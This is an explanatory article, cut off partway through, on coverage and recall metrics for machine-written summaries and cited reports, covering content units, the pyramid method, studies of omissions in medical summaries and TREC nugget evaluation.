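# Recall-oriented metrics for AI-written summaries and cited reports

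## What coverage metrics measure

A coverage metric measures how much of the expected information a text contains. Researchers apply such metrics to summaries, long answers and cited reports, many of which are now written by large language models (LLMs). The evaluator first breaks the expected information into content units, short statements that someone can mark as present in or absent from a text. The units for a given request make up its fact list, and coverage is the share of the list that the text expresses. Summarization researchers call the unit a "summary content unit". It is called a "nugget" in the evaluations at TREC, the yearly Text Retrieval Conference of the US standards institute NIST, and a "key point" in other work.

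Suppose someone lists eight facts, A to H, from a file of documents about the recall of an electric heater. A four-sentence machine summary of the file contains A, C, G and a further fact, X, which the documents support but which is not on the list.

| | Fact | On the list | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The maker has recalled the model | yes | yes |
| B | A faulty thermostat is the cause | yes | no |
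| C | Owners reported twelve fires | yes | yes |
| D | Owners should stop using the heater | yes | no |
| E | The maker offers refunds | yes | no |
| F | Shops sold the model from 2022 to 2024 | yes | no |
| G | Two factories made it | yes | yes |
| H | The maker's share price fell | yes | no |
| X | The firm had ignored an earlier complaint | no | yes |

Every sentence of the summary is true. Its reader learns how many factories made the heater and does not learn to stop using it.

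### Precision, recall and faithfulness

Precision and recall come from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the items a system returned that are right, and recall is the share of the items it should have returned that it did return. To measure precision for a text, evaluators usually split it into single claims and check each one against the source. The share of claims the source supports measures the text's faithfulness, which omissions don't affect. The heater summary makes four claims and the documents support all four, so its faithfulness is 4/4. Coverage is recall applied to content. The summary includes three of the eight facts on the list, so its coverage is 3/8, or 0.375. One could also compute precision against the fact list, which would give 3/4 because X matches nothing on it, but recent work on generated text mostly uses "precision" to mean the share of claims the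 source supports.

Even the most careful claim check would not reveal that the thermostat is missing, because the check starts from the summary's sentences and none of them concerns the thermostat. As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), missing information leaves no text in the output to inspect. Shortening the summary would not lower its faithfulness score either. The single sentence "The maker has recalled the model" has a faithfulness of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.125.

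Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested whether this happens with real models. The test applied fixed rules to Formula 1 timing data to list the pit stops, tyre changes and results that an explanation of a race decision should mention. Six models wrote explanations in three languages. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision (0.89) and the lowest coverage (0.46), while claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision (0.82) and the highest coverage (0.84). Grok-4.3 made about four claims per explanation and claude-sonnet-4-6 about twelve. However, precise models are not always terse. In English, grok-4.3 ranked second on precision and first on coverage, although a platform's content filter had removed 71 of its English test cases. Five of the models also received a prompt asking for every supportable fact, and their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. That result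 is strange enough that it should be repeated with other prompts before anyone relies on it. The fact list includes everything the rules derive, which may not be everything a racing fan would want to know.

Most research on long answers has nevertheless measured precision, with a smaller body of work on recall, according to the review of the field in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Part of the reason is that recall needs a denominator. *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the request, the level of detail that the reader wants and the need behind the question. One shortcut is to fix a number K in advance and score an answer with S supported facts as S/K, up to a maximum of 1. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*,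 object that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the score does not identify the missing facts. With K set to 4, the heater summary would get full marks. Their alternative is to gather the relevant facts from a set of source texts, sort them into covered and missing, and compute:

coverage = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

For the heater, this is 3/(3 + 5). The formula counts the number of factories as heavily as the safety instruction, so some schemes give the units different weights. The formula also treats the facts as independent. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics* argues that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping. In the heater example, a text could contain both B and C without making clear that the thermostat caused the fires.

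### The two judgements behind an omission

A text omits a fact when the fact is salient, meaning that it belongs in the text, and the text does not express it. The heater summary lacks the share price, but this is not an omission, because few owners would need it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the omissions in a medical summary as the source sentences that are important and not covered. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split for hospital summaries, and defines a sentence's salience as the probability that a clinician would include its content. Someone checking faithfulness works through a fixed set of claims, whereas someone looking for omissions has to read the whole patient record, decide which facts matter and then search the summary for them.

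The two judgements go wrong for different reasons. Salience depends on the reader. An owner needs D, an investor may want H first, and a journalist would probably choose X over most of the list. Whether a text expresses a fact depends on its wording, so if the summary contained "several fires", an evaluator would have to decide whether that is close enough to C.

Trained people disagree about the combined judgement even when they read the same papers. Lin and colleagues had two board-certified clinicians review 250 candidate omissions that a detector had found in 25 machine-written summaries. Both clinicians confirmed 71, only one confirmed another 70, and neither confirmed the remaining 109. The clinicians therefore disagreed on about half of the 141 candidates that at least one of them called an omission. Bedi and colleagues also had two clinicians label omissions, and compared the labels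 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F1 was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes from doctor-patient conversations.

A labeller that judges importance one sentence at a time may also mark more content as important than a summary can hold. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label source sentences for one set of discharge summaries, and it labelled 61% of them as omissions. The summaries were about a tenth as long as their sources. Hospital notes repeat themselves, so one summary sentence can cover many source sentences, but summaries of that length probably could not have held everything GPT-5 marked as important. The omission rate therefore depends on how readily the labeller calls a sentence important, as well as on what the summarizer left out.

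### Covering facts and retrieving documents

Many systems search for documents before they write, and search has its own, older notion of recall. Suppose a search on the heater returns ten relevant news stories that all repeat A and C, while the only notice that mentions the thermostat ranks eleventh. All ten stories count as successes, because assessors in standard test collections judge each document independently. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes high document recall as sufficient for coverage but not necessary. A system that finds every relevant document has found every fact in them, but two well-chosen documents might contain all eight facts.

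Samuel and colleagues compared the two notions on seven collections. They scored the top 20 documents of each search on nDCG, which rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top, and on subtopic recall, the share of the expected units that those documents together contain. On a multilingual news collection with only 19 requests, re-sorting one system's results with a second model barely changed nDCG (0.819 to 0.821) but lowered subtopic recall from 0.836 to 0.786. Averaged over all seven collections, the same configuration came first on both scores, so the two notions often agree, but a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

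Retrieval affects the written text because a model that receives no document about the thermostat has no source for B. Even with the document, the model can leave B out.

### Judges and measures of agreement

Matching means deciding whether a text expresses a given unit, and two automatic methods for it are common. One is an entailment check, which tests whether a passage P implies a sentence S. The direction matters because "Owners reported twelve fires" implies "there were fires", but not the reverse. A faithfulness test uses the source as P and a summary sentence as S, while a coverage test uses the summary as P and a fact from the list as S. Dejl and colleagues count a fact as covered when some statement in the answer entails it. Small ready-made entailment models can be weak at this. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with a chosen fact present in one summary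 of each pair and missing from the other. Given a random summary of each kind, the best entailment model they tried rated the one without its fact as more likely to omit it 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The other method is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to make a judgement that a human assessor would otherwise make. To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its labels with people's, often using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most labels are the same, because two raters who each mark 90% of units as absent at random will agree on 82% of them.

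Lin and colleagues had two clinicians and GPT-5-mini label 300 sentences from patient records as directly included in a summary, indirectly related to it or unrelated. The clinicians chose the same label for 81% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.65 (weighted to penalize near misses less). GPT-5-mini agreed with one clinician on 71% of the sentences (kappa 0.45) and with the other on 69% (kappa 0.41). These figures make GPT-5-mini look clearly worse than a second clinician, but a third annotator, who did not know who had chosen which label, sided with the model on 26 of the 58 sentences where the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the model.

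Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and -1 means they are reversed. It is used here mainly to test whether an automatic score ranks systems as human assessors do. Santillana's six models in Portuguese make 15 pairs. Precision and coverage put four of these in the same order and ten in opposite order, with one tie, so tau is -0.4. Several of the gaps between scores are only a few thousandths, so the exact value means little.

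### How often summaries leave things out

The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where physicians have compared summaries with patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 chart summaries by GPT-4. Two reviewers sorted the comments and found 46 reports of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. One summary omitted a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, which was in a note the model had received. Another described severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

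The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of input and output together. Physicians complained about that limit in 27 comments, and some of the missing facts may have been in notes that never reached the model. The counts include only what physicians noticed and chose to write down. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than hallucination. If they are right, 46 is more likely to be too low than too high.

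Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, searched more systematically. Two emergency residents compared each of 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original note, section by section. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. They counted as an omission anything in the note that they judged relevant and the summary lacked. The hallucination figure is probably inflated because in 15 cases GPT-4 had filled in words blanked out to protect the patient's identity. Most errors had little potential for harm, but two omissions, a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement, could have led to permanent harm. The older GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 64% of its summaries and omitted something in 50%, so GPT-4 was much more faithful but its coverage was hardly better.

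Later results also show more omissions than hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) tabulates a hospital study of Gemini 2.5 Pro in which 25 of 100 summaries had omissions and 2 had hallucinations. In the table's only direct comparison with physicians, GPT-4 Turbo made more omissions per discharge narrative (1.75 against 0.86) but slightly fewer hallucinations (0.23 against 0.31).

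How many omissions reviewers find depends heavily on how hard they look. The 25 summaries that Lin and colleagues examined also came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of them (96%). For each summary, the clinicians had the detector's ranked list of ten candidate omissions. The list does not explain the whole gap between 96% and the 25% from the study in Hudon's table, because the summaries, prompts and standards also differed. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the model's omission rate.

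The choice of reference answer matters as much. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to 75 open questions about cancer research papers with the combined answers of three experts. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro had any hallucinations, but GPT-5 had 67 omissions and Gemini 68. Most omissions were minor, except for some about research methods, such as failing to comment on sample size. GPT-5 also made 62 additions, and Gemini 51, that the papers supported but none of the experts had mentioned. Like X in the heater summary, these additions would not have raised a score based on the experts' answers.

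## Building the list of expected facts from several human summaries

One way to get a fact list is to have a person read the documents and write a model summary, but people who summarize the same material choose different content. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes an early experiment in which six people each selected 20 sentences from each of ten magazine articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20. When people repeated the task, they agreed with their earlier choices 55% of the time.

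Until 2004 the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), NIST's yearly evaluation of summarization systems, relied on one model summary per topic. For each clause in the model summary, an assessor estimated how much of its meaning a new summary expressed, in steps of 20%. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, report that some human summaries scored this way got as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. They proposed the pyramid method, which uses several model summaries and treats the differences between them as information.

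### From several summaries to weighted units

The method has five steps:

1. Several people read the same documents, and each writes a summary of the same length.
2. An annotator looks for similar sentences in different summaries and marks the parts that express the same information. Each piece of shared information becomes a content unit, no longer than a clause, with a label in the annotator's own words. Information that only one writer included also becomes a unit.
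3. The annotator gives each unit a weight equal to the number of writers who included it.
4. An annotator matches a new summary to the units and adds up the weights of the units it expresses.
5. The evaluator divides that total by the highest total a summary of a given size could earn.

In one of Nenkova and Passonneau's examples, four people summarized news about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. All four mentioned that two Libyans were accused, so this unit has weight 4. One wrote "accused" where the others wrote "indicted", and the annotators counted both as the same information. Three gave the year of the indictment, which became a separate unit of weight 3. The rest of the four sentences, one from each summary, yielded nine more units.

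The pyramid method is named for the shape of the result. A few units appear in every summary and form the top tier, while many appear in only one and form the base. Four 100-word news summaries typically gave 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten gave about 60.

Suppose that four people summarize the heater documents and each includes five facts:

| Writer | Facts included |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, G, H |
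| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | A, B, D, E, F |

The recall (A) and the thermostat (B) get weight 4. The fires (C) and the instruction to stop using the heater (D) get 3, the refunds (E) and the sales dates (F) get 2, and the factories (G) and the share price (H) get 1. An evaluator with only one model summary could not have weighted the facts, and the result would have depended on which writer's summary it was. The machine summary, which contains A, C, G and X, covers three of writer 1's five facts but only one of writer 4's.

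The facts can be ranked by importance because the writers disagreed about which to include. If all four had chosen the same five facts, every unit would have had weight 4, and the list would not have separated the essential from the merely useful. Because length is limited, each writer has to leave some facts out, so including a fact counts as a vote for it. Nobody has to rate importance on a scale, which people do inconsistently.

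The weights also allow for different summaries that are equally good. A five-fact heater summary earns the highest possible total with A, B, C, D and either E or F. The scheme assumes that the writers are equally capable, as Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) acknowledge in *The Pyramid Method*, so a careless writer's vote counts as much as a careful one's.

### The original and modified scores

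Let n be the number of writers, and let tier i contain the units of weight i. If tier i has tᵢ units and the new summary expresses sᵢ of them, the summary earns the weight

W = Σ i × sᵢ, with i running from 1 to n.

The best total for a summary of m units comes from filling it from the top tier down. Let j be the tier at which the count of units, starting from the top, first reaches m. Then

Max(m) = Σ i × tᵢ + j × (m − Σ tᵢ), with both sums running from i = j + 1 to n.

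The pyramid score is W / Max(m). In the original 2004 version, m is the number of units in the summary being scored, including units that are not on the list. In the modified version, which Nenkova and her colleagues introduced for DUC 2005, m is the average number of units in the human summaries.

The machine summary earns 4 for A, 3 for C, 1 for G and nothing for X, so W is 8. It has four units, and the best four on the list are A, B, C and D, which earn 14. The original score is therefore 8/14, or 0.57. The human writers averaged five units, and the best five earn 16, so the modified score is 8/16, or 0.50. Other summaries show how the two versions behave:

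| Facts in the summary | Weight earned | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, G, X | 8 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| A, C, G | 8 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| A | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| A to H | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/16 = 1.25 |

Although X is true, deleting it raises the original score, and a summary that mentions only the recall gets full marks. Nenkova and colleagues therefore compare the original score to precision and the modified score to recall. The modified score is better for finding omissions. It also saves work, because the annotator doesn't have to decide how many units the unmatched text contains.

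The modified score can exceed 1 when a summary contains more facts than the average human summary. Nenkova and colleagues say that this never happened in practice, but their systems had the same length limit as the human writers. Without that limit, a long machine-written answer could easily score above 1, so an evaluator would need to fix the length or cap the score.

### How many writers a stable list needs

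Nenkova and Passonneau tested the method on three DUC topics from 2003: the Lockerbie case, a crisis at Philippine Airlines, and a topic about China. Each topic had about ten articles and four human summaries of 100 words. The researchers collected six more summaries per topic from students with strong verbal skills.

They first checked whether the list depends on who builds it. Each independently divided the same four Philippine Airlines summaries into units. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can also give credit for partial agreement. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.67 are good. Each summary's score differed by at most 0.08 between the two lists. This was a small test on a single topic, and the annotators had invented the method.

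To see how many writers are enough, they scored each summary against lists built from different combinations of the other nine on its topic. With a single writer, changing the writer could change a summary's score by as much as 0.5. They used the nine-writer list as the standard and treated two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06. For each smaller list, they counted how often comparing a pair of summaries led to a different result than with the nine-writer list. In a separate test, they ranked five summaries using lists built from the other five, and compared each ranking with the one from the nine-writer list using Spearman's correlation, which runs from -1 to 1.

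| Writers | Wrong verdicts on pairs | Better and worse summary swapped* | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

*Among pairs that differ under the nine-writer list.

Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five writers offer the best balance between effort and stability. With four or more, the remaining errors were mostly failures to detect a real difference. The perfect correlation for five writers is based on only three lists, one per topic. The test also favours small lists somewhat, because each is part of the nine-writer list used as the standard. It used only short news summaries written by humans, so the results may not apply to long machine-written reports.

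A list built from only a few summaries can underweight facts that many writers would include. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against the list from the three other original writers, but 0.52 against a list from nine writers. It had left out the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific and the president's role in ending the shutdown. Those facts had low weights among the first three writers but were popular among the nine.

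Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren, who analysed 50 summaries of one text in a similar way, concluded that a stable list needs 20 to 30 writers. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to how stability was defined. Teufel and van Halteren required an average rank correlation above 0.95, which counts every change of order, even between nearly equal scores. If six systems scored from 0.69 down to 0.64 on one list and in the reverse order on another, their rank correlation would be -1, but the 0.06 rule would treat all six as tied on both lists. Four or five writers may therefore be enough to tell a good summary from a poor one, but ranking systems with similar scores takes many more.

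### Large-scale use in 2005 and 2006

DUC 2005 was the method's first large trial. Systems had to write 250-word summaries in response to a request, such as one to explain an industrial espionage case between two carmakers. For each of 20 topics, a team at Columbia University built a list from seven human summaries. Volunteers, mostly from the participating research groups, then matched 27 summaries per topic to the lists.

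Two annotators independently matched the summaries for six of the topics. Their agreement on alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, well below the 0.81 of the original test, although that test measured agreement on building a list, not on matching summaries to one. The annotators had little training and worked under time pressure, with 88 to 171 units to check for every summary. Their modified scores were more consistent than their individual decisions, with a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line) of between 0.78 and 0.95 for each topic. Annotators who disagree about particular facts can still arrive at similar totals, so these correlations don't mean that the annotators' judgments about which facts are missing are as reliable as the scores.

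*Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005* (Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues) found few significant differences among systems, and the best systems scored about half as well as humans. For 2006, the organizers cut the number of human summaries per topic from seven to four and used only the modified score. Under new guidelines, annotators were to split some of the shared units so that they would less often face a summary that expressed only half of one. Annotators also checked each other's work.

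In 2006, sixteen systems did significantly better than the baseline, compared with two the year before. *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference* (Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues) credits a combination of better systems and better procedures, but notes that the topics may also have been easier. Scores varied widely by topic, with averages ranging from 0.065 on the hardest to 0.357 on the easiest. On the easiest topic, one system with middling overall results got one of the two highest scores in the whole evaluation. A pyramid score for a single topic is therefore a poor measure of a system's general performance.

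### Cheaper and finer units

The inventors called building a pyramid laborious. *Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method* (2005), a first attempt at automation, grouped pieces of text by similarity and got its best results by counting shared words. Later tools automated more of the work, but PyrScore still needed a list built by hand, and PEAK was slow and produced many variants of the same unit.

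*PyrEval* (Gao, Warner and Passonneau, 2018) automates the whole procedure. It splits the human summaries into clause-like segments and represents each segment as a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It groups similar segments from different summaries into units, favouring groupings that give the usual pyramid shape, with few units at the top and many at the bottom. It then matches new summaries to the units in the same way. It took about five minutes to process four human and 22 machine summaries on one DUC topic.

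PyrEval's scores correlated at 0.89 with manual pyramid scores on 20 student summaries. On five years of NIST data, the average correlation per topic was only 0.41 to 0.55, depending on the year, and individual topics ranged from -0.14 to 0.89. One cause was that PyrEval treated compounds such as "booster seat" as separate words, which led it to group unrelated statements. Its results were too uneven for it to replace human annotators on any particular topic.

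*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) simplified the list itself. Crowd workers write the units and nobody merges or weights them, so a fact that three writers mention can appear three times. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues simplified the list further to build the RoSE benchmark, using a single reference summary per document and no weights. They divided each reference into "atomic content units", each with one elementary fact and the minimum context it needs. The researchers wrote all the units themselves, as part of more than 150 hours of in-house annotation, and crowd workers then matched the output of 28 systems to the units.

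The crowd workers' agreement had an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.66 in an earlier collection of the same kind. Smaller units probably helped, because they leave less room for partial matches. Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible, and that two people could write different units from the same reference. They argue that this does not bias comparisons, since every system is scored against the same list. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but one summary's coverage score still depends on how someone divided the reference.

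In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to make the division more systematic by writing question-and-answer pairs for each verb in the reference. Suppose the reference states that a British firm developed a vaccine, and a summary states only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The summary gets no credit for the atomic unit, but it does get credit for the pair establishing that someone developed the vaccine. The method produced an average of 17 pairs per reference, compared with 11 atomic units in RoSE. For 21% of the verbs, a summary expressed some of the pairs but not others. Agreement on matching was 0.74, so the finer division did not make matching less consistent. Crowd workers paid about $10 an hour did most of the work that had previously required experts.

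### Replacing human-made units with machine-made ones

Language models can now divide a reference summary into content units in seconds. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tested whether these units work as well as human-written ones. They took three collections with human-written units and human pyramid scores, and divided the same references using GPT-4 and several other methods. They also used whole sentences as units for a baseline. They used the same entailment model for matching in every case.

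The table gives the Pearson correlation with the human scores. In each cell, the first figure is for comparing systems and the second is for comparing individual summaries of the same documents.

| Units | PyrXSum (one reference, about 21 words) | RealSumm (one reference, about 64 words) | TAC 2009 (four references, about 387 words in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.76 |
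| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.97 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.73 |

Whole sentences are good enough for comparing systems, because errors on individual summaries average out. For judging individual short summaries, human-written units were clearly better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's were better than sentences. On the longer references of TAC 2009 (a NIST evaluation that succeeded DUC), sentences did slightly better than GPT-4's units.

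The comparison probably overstates the advantage of human units. The human scores came from matching those same units, and Nawrath and colleagues used an entailment model that earlier researchers had trained on human units from another year. When annotators inspected a sample of units directly, they rated GPT-4's about as highly as the human ones. GPT-4 is also an old model now. But the study automated only the division of summaries into units. People still wrote the reference summaries, and so decided which facts belonged on the list.

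### What evaluators use now

Much recent work still uses content units but usually takes them from a single reference summary and doesn't weight them. Software can both extract the units and match them. For example, *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trained one model to write RoSE's atomic units and another to check for them. Full pyramids built from several writers' summaries are still used as test data. *PreSumm* (2025), which predicts how well systems will summarize a document before they do so, checks its predictions against old pyramid scores. The predictions also correlated with how much human writers agreed, which suggests that some documents suit a consensus list better than others.

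Going back to one reference brings back the problem the pyramid method was meant to solve. *References Matter* (2025) found that automatic scores based on word overlap with human references often ranked systems differently when the reference changed. The rankings generally became more stable with more references. Content units depend less on wording than word overlap does, but units drawn from one summary still reflect that writer's choice of facts.

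Some researchers now use summaries written by models instead of people. In *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026), nine language models summarize the same article, and GPT-4o-mini extracts the content units. A program groups equivalent units and weights each one by the size of its group. A summary's score is the sum of its units' weights, divided by the square root of the summary's length. Wang and colleagues use the scores to choose examples for training a smaller model, and the method did slightly better at this than several alternatives.

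A list built from model summaries can't reveal an omission that all the models share. If all nine leave out the instruction to stop using the heater, the instruction never reaches the list. Model summaries also provide less independent votes than human ones, because *References Matter* found that they resemble each other more. The case for using models is that they no longer write worse summaries than people. In the same study, three students rated summaries of 48 documents on a scale of 1 to 5. For relevance, the human summaries averaged 4.22, and the averages for the four models ranged from 4.07 to 4.26.

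### Whether popular facts are the important ones

One objection to any weighting by votes, human or machine, is that the facts most writers include may not be the ones that matter most to a reader. A heater summary with A, B, C, E and F earns 15 of the 16 available points, or 0.94 on both versions of the score, even though it omits D, the instruction to stop using the heater. Nenkova and Passonneau allow other weights, but even if an evaluator raised the weight of D to 10, this summary would still score 15/23, or 0.65.

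Weighting facts by popularity also favours general statements. Passonneau and colleagues noticed in the 2006 data that "Exercise helps arthritis" had the maximum weight of 4, while a statement that a type of knee surgery appears to reduce pain had a weight of 1. A patient considering surgery needs the less popular fact. General statements may appear in more summaries partly because they make sense on their own and fit anywhere.

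Passonneau and Nenkova's 2003 report describes the number of writers who include a fact as one indirect source of evidence for its perceived importance, and suggests that asking people to judge the source material directly might work equally well. The best evidence that this number is a useful guide comes from DUC 2005, where two NIST assessors separately rated how well each summary responded to the request. Across 25 systems, the modified pyramid score correlated with the two assessors' ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, and the assessors' ratings correlated with each other at 0.83. Scores based on how many of seven writers included each fact therefore predicted an assessor's ratings of the systems about as well as a second assessor's ratings did. These are averages over 20 topics, though, so a single missing safety instruction would hardly affect them.

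Liu and colleagues got a very different result with one reference and no weights. They asked crowd workers to read each article and rate how well summaries by 12 systems covered its important information. The correlation between these ratings and the length-adjusted coverage scores was -0.09. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, which correlated at 0.88 with summary length and at 0.93 with ratings by people who had not seen the article. They are probably right that the ratings mostly reflect general taste. But the references may also have contributed. They were the highlights published with news articles, and crowd workers rated them below the output of all four models they were compared with.

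The two results suggest that votes are a reasonable guide to a fact's importance when several writers answer the same request as the system. Even then, a fact whose omission could hurt someone needs a separate check, because a summary can leave it out and still get a high total score.

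## Building the list from source documents when there is no model answer

The pyramid method needs several people to summarize the same documents before anyone can score a machine's summary. Most requests have no model answer, and the facts may be scattered over millions of web pages. Evaluators can instead take the facts from the documents, or from what many systems wrote about them. TREC began doing this in 2003 with its lists of facts, called "nuggets".

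### The first nugget lists

NIST first tried the idea in a pilot with 25 questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?", which eight runs answered from news articles. As Voorhees explains in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, an assessor read all the answers to a question, along with a short definition by the question's author, and listed facts about the subject, called nuggets. The assessor then marked a nugget as vital if a good definition had to contain it. The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had three vital nuggets (his work as an actor, his accident and his treatment) and three others (his autobiography and two kinds of activism). TREC later called non-vital nuggets "okay".

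A second assessor made a separate list for each question. Scoring with either set of lists ranked the eight runs in the same order, except for two with almost equal scores. This was an easy test because the runs were very different. For example, answers averaged 34 characters in one run and 1,237 in another.

NIST used nugget lists in its question-answering track from 2003 to 2005. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that NIST collected all participants' answers, removed the systems' names and gave the answers to one assessor, who built the list from them and from research done while writing the question. This saves effort because the systems do most of the searching, but a fact that no system found gets onto the list only if the assessor already knows about it.

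### From a document collection to a list

Current TREC lists start from documents. Nobody can read a whole collection, so the organizers combine the documents that each participating system ranked highest into a pool, and assessors judge only those. In the 2024 NeuCLIR track, systems used English requests to search Chinese, Persian and Russian news. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes pools with the top 100 documents from each team's priority runs and the top 50 from other runs. Out of about three million Chinese documents, assessors judged an average of 700 per topic and found roughly 2% of those 700 relevant.

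The next step is to extract facts from the relevant documents. The threshold for relevance can be low. In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), systems searched 113 million web passages and wrote answers of up to 400 words. For this track, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, extracted facts from every pooled document graded "related" or better. The grades came from NIST assessors for some lists and from an LLM-based tool called UMBRELA for others.

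Suppose the pool for the heater contains the official recall notice, several news stories and a letter from a regulator. One story mentions twelve fires and another says that a dozen heaters burned, so the evaluator merges the two statements into C. The letter contains X, the complaint the firm had ignored. A list made from these documents can include X even though none of the four human writers in the earlier example did.

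The documents also contain the heater's colour, the address of the head office and a remark by a spokesman. Because no writer has already cut these details to meet a length limit, evaluators have to decide what belongs on the list. They usually label units as vital or okay and limit the number of units.

### How far the labels depend on the labeller

Labelling a unit vital matters a great deal when only vital units count towards recall, as they did at TREC from 2003 to 2005. In 2005, the only vital unit for a question about the F16 fighter plane was that the first F16s were built in 1974, so an answer that described the plane well but left out the year scored zero. Of that year's 75 questions, 21 had only one or two vital units. At least half the runs scored zero on 44 of the 75.

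Lin and Demner-Fushman tested how much the labels depend on the assessor. Nine people, mostly graduate students or volunteers from the research community, relabelled every unit from the three years. They saw the questions and the units but not the documents. Lin and Demner-Fushman then rescored all the runs with each person's labels and compared the rankings with the official ones. Kendall's tau averaged 0.90 for 2003, 0.92 for 2004 and 0.88 for 2005.

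The choice of labeller therefore had only a modest effect on the ranking of systems. The effect on single questions can be much larger, since changing one label on the F16 list could turn a zero into full marks. All ten labellers, including the original assessor, worked with the same units, so the experiment could not show whether another assessor would have written down different facts.

Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed giving each unit a weight equal to the number of people who call it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. The idea of votes comes from the pyramid method, but here the voters only label a finished list, which takes much less time than writing summaries. Rankings based on all ten people's votes had an average tau of 0.93 to 0.94 with the rankings from each person's own labels. Most of the gain came from the second labeller, and adding more made no significant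 difference. More votes also greatly reduced the number of questions on which the median score was zero. TREC adopted the weights in 2006, and Dang and Lin's *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* found that combining several assessors' judgments made the evaluation more stable.

A vote on a finished list is weaker evidence than a pyramid vote in one respect, because a labeller can call everything vital, while the writer of a summary has to choose what fits the length limit.

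### Assessors, edited drafts and models

In the 2024 RAG track, Pradeep and colleagues made lists in three ways. For 20 topics, NIST assessors read the relevant documents and wrote up to 20 units, which took about 2.5 hours per topic. For another 36 topics, assessors edited a machine-made draft of 30 units while consulting the documents, which took about an hour per topic. A model made lists for all 301 topics without human help. At the same rates, writing 301 lists by hand would take about 750 hours, and editing machine-made drafts would take about 300.

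The model's lists came from AutoNuggetizer, a set of prompts for GPT-4o. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the query, some relevant passages and the current list, which is empty at first.
2. It updates the list so that the units best provide the information the query requires. Each unit may have 1 to 12 words. The prompt asks for at most 30 units, without redundancy and in order of importance, and expresses a preference for more interesting information.
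3. After the model has gone through all the relevant documents, a second prompt asks it to label the units vital or okay, at most ten at a time.
4. The program sorts the units by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay units and occasionally a vital one.
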